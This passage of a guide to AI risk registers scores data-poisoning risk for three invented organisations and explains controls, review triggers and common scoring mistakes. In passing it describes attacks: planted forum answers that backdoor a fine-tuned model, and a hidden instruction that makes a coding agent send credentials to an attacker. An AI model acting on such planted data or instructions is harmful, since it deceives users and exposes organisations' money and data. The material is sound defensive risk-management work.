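Published examples are little help in choosing a score. Several catalogues of AI threats have a separate entry for poisoning, including IBM's *Data poisoning risk for AI*, FINOS's *Data Poisoning*, which covers financial services, and *data poisoning* in the draft requirements for HITRUST's security certification. None of these three entries includes a likelihood or impact score.

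*Data Poisoning*, an entry in an open-source risk catalogue, goes into more detail. It lists conditions that make an attack more likely, such as retraining on users' data without checking it for anomalies, and names an owner for each control. It gives no score either, and nearly all of its advice is for organisations that train models.

The registers that do give scores leave poisoning out. Aona's *AI Risk Register Template* contains 30 scored risks, none of them poisoning. *AI Project Risk Register* (2026), a sample with 20 risks for an invoice-processing system, mentions poisoning only as an example of a security risk. CDDO's toolkit does the same. The closest comparisons are these:

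| Register | Risk | Likelihood × impact |
|---|---|---|
| Aona | Prompt injection | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Aona | An agent acts beyond its intended scope | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Aona | A vendor changes its model without notice | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Aona | A breach at a vendor exposes data | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| *AI Project Risk Register* | Someone designs an invoice to fool the model | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| *AI Project Risk Register* | Someone extracts training data by questioning the model | 1 × 4 = 4 |

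A note beside the last risk explains that it has a low probability "but included for completeness". By that standard, poisoning would qualify too.

The invoice project has a better reason to include poisoning. Its model learns from past invoices, and the plan is to retrain it every quarter. A supplier could submit invoices designed to teach the model a false pattern. The register covers invoices that fool the finished model but not invoices that corrupt the next version. Under the exposure rule, this project should have a separate entry for poisoning.

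### Entries for A, B and C

The specimen entries below use CDDO's scale. A likelihood below 5 per cent scores 1, 5 to 20 per cent scores 2, 20 to 50 per cent scores 3, and 50 to 80 per cent scores 4. For impact, a loss of £50,000 to £200,000 scores 3, £200,000 to £1 million scores 4, and anything higher scores 5. The scale doesn't specify a period, so the entries use one year. All the estimates are invented, but the reasons for them come from published evidence.

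| Field | Organisation A | Organisation B | Organisation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Wrong policy summary from the vendor's chatbot | Poisoned fine-tuning data | Coding agent runs a hostile command |
| Cause | An ordinary model error, a hidden instruction in a document, or poisoned training data | Someone plants false answers, with or without a trigger, on a forum that B copies | A hidden instruction, a tampered software package, or a poisoned model |
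| Event | The summary omits an exclusion, and A sends it to a client | B trains on the answers, and its assistant states a false rule about notice periods | The agent sends live cloud credentials to an attacker |
| Consequence | The client suffers an uninsured loss; A pays compensation and rechecks old letters | Letting agencies send flawed notices and claim against B, which must retrain its model | The attacker copies payment records and moves money |
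| Likelihood before controls | 50–80%, nearly all from ordinary errors; poisoning alone 0.005–0.5% | 0.5–8% | 5–20%, mostly from prompt injection; poisoning alone 0.01–1% |
| Impact before controls | £50,000–£200,000 | About £300,000 | £2 million–£20 million |
| Inherent risk | 4 × 3 = 12 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Owner | Head of client services | Head of product | Head of engineering |
| Controls | Staff read each letter; a program checks that every exclusion appears in the summary; the contract requires the vendor to report incidents | B holds new posts apart until a housing lawyer has checked them; it records each source, tests the finished model and keeps the old one | Agents have no live payment credentials and connect only to approved addresses; a person approves downloaded scripts; C keeps logs and a tested replacement model |
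| Residual risk | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Response | Mitigate, then accept the remainder | Mitigate, then accept the remainder | Mitigate, then accept the remainder |
| Next review | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027, or before the next fine-tuning run if that is sooner | 1 March 2027, or before agents get new permissions if that is sooner |

### Why the entries differ

The causes differ because the organisations control different things. A and C can't tell from a bad result whether the vendor's data was poisoned, so they group poisoning with other causes of the same harm. B can inspect the forum posts it collects, so it has a separate entry for them. B should also name the original developer's data as a cause in its entry on suppliers.

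A's overall likelihood is by far the highest, because language models often omit details without any attacker. Poisoning accounts for only a tiny part of that likelihood, since an attacker would have to affect a commercial model and the change would have to survive post-training. C's range for poisoning is somewhat higher than A's, because stolen payment credentials are worth more to a criminal than a misleading summary, and C's agents read more outside text that could contain a trigger.

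For B, the range is 0.5 to 8 per cent, a factor of four on either side of the earlier estimate of 2 per cent. Anyone can post on the forum, and a simple backdoor may need fewer than 100 examples, but few people would gain from a false rule about notice periods. Most of the range falls in the lowest band, but B scores it 2 because the top end is above 5 per cent.

B's impact comes from the earlier example, in which agencies sent 4,800 flawed notices in six months. If 5 per cent of those led to claims of £1,000 each, and retraining cost £60,000, the total would be:

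4,800 × 0.05 × £1,000 + £60,000 = £300,000

A's loss is smaller because it affects only A's own clients. C's is much larger because an attacker with live credentials can reach the whole payment system.

The owners differ because each must be able to act on the risk. A's head of client services can change how staff check letters, B's head of product can stop a training run, and C's head of engineering can remove an agent's permissions. Quinn and colleagues suggest that a risk manager, separate from the owner, may handle the day-to-day response.

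Each organisation's controls depend on what it can change. A mostly checks text, while C restricts actions. For companies that use agents, OWASP's *AI Security Overview* recommends assuming that prompt injection will sometimes succeed and limiting the damage it can do. C's limits also work against a backdoor. B needs controls on data, and *Data Poisoning* suggests another that would suit it: no single person should be able to both add training data and approve a training run.

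A's controls lower the likelihood but not the impact, because an omission that gets past the checks costs as much as before. B's checks make an attack less likely to succeed, and its records limit the cost. If B finds the false rule after one month and can trace the affected answers, only 800 notices are flawed, and the loss falls to about £100,000. C's controls reduce the likelihood to below 5 per cent. They also reduce the impact to between £200,000 and £1 million, because the agent no longer holds the credentials whose misuse would do the most harm.

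A has the highest residual score even though C could suffer the largest loss. This is mostly due to ordinary errors and doesn't mean that poisoning is a greater threat to A.

All three inherent scores fall in the medium band of Aona's template, which runs from 6 to 14 and calls for a review at least every quarter. Using the residual scores would allow more time between reviews for B and C, but those scores are correct only while the controls work. B and C also have earlier deadlines because one new dataset or permission could immediately make their entries out of date.

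### When to review an entry early

Some events should prompt a review without waiting for the next date. ThinkTech's *AI Risk Register Template* includes model updates, new data sources, user complaints and incidents among its triggers. For poisoning, the most important events are:

| Event | What to change or check |
|---|---|
| Someone confirms poisoning in a production model | The likelihood, and whether the organisation uses that model or a related one |
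| The vendor reports a problem | The affected versions, the logs, and whether to stop using the model |
| The organisation moves from chat to agents | The impact, the owner and the agents' permissions; an entry like A's may need to become one like C's |
| The organisation starts its first fine-tuning project | A separate entry, written before anyone collects data |
| The vendor releases a new model version | The organisation's own tests, which it should repeat |
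| Staff stop reviewing the output | The likelihood that a bad output causes harm |
| A reliable defence against prompt injection appears | The combined likelihood, of which poisoning may now be a larger part |

A vendor may add agent features to a chatbot that staff already use, so an organisation can easily miss the change. A's entry would be wrong as soon as the chatbot could send letters itself.

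Quinn and colleagues also recommend indicators that give warning before a loss. C could count its agents' attempts to connect to unapproved addresses. B could track how many of its forum posts come from new accounts. A sudden rise in either figure would be a reason to investigate, though it would not prove poisoning.

### Common mistakes

One mistake is to score the vendor's risk as the organisation's own. Suppose that a vendor has a 2 per cent yearly chance of someone poisoning its model, and that one such attack in 20 would affect insurance summaries. The chance that matters to A is:

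0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

Even that is only the chance of a bad summary, which A's staff may still catch. The impact also differs, since the vendor has to repair a model while A has to compensate clients. Customers make the same mistake with controls when they lower their residual score because the vendor says it filters its data. They should lower it only if they have evidence that the filtering works.

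Another mistake is to accept a risk that nobody owns. An entry might list the owner as "AI vendor" and the response as "accept", but a vendor can't accept a loss on A's behalf. Someone at A with the authority to bear the loss has to decide that. Quinn and colleagues add that the organisation must keep monitoring risks it has accepted. The problem is common enough that Aona lists it as a risk, with a score of 9. In its example, the security team assumes that legal is responsible, and legal assumes that IT is.

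Organisations also write "poisoning" when they mean prompt injection or a tampered document store. If a planted document misleads C's agents, asking the vendor for a certificate about its training data won't help. C needs to remove the document and restrict who can add to the store. It may also have to delete the copies its search system made, because OWASP warns that deleting a source document doesn't automatically remove them.

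Finally, an organisation can set a limit it cannot meet. CDDO's toolkit lists data poisoning as an example under "no tolerance", its strictest attitude to security risk. A company that used a model trained on web text would break that rule from the first day, because nobody can show that the text contains no poison. The company could instead set a limit on harm that it can check, such as allowing no agent to move money without a person's approval.
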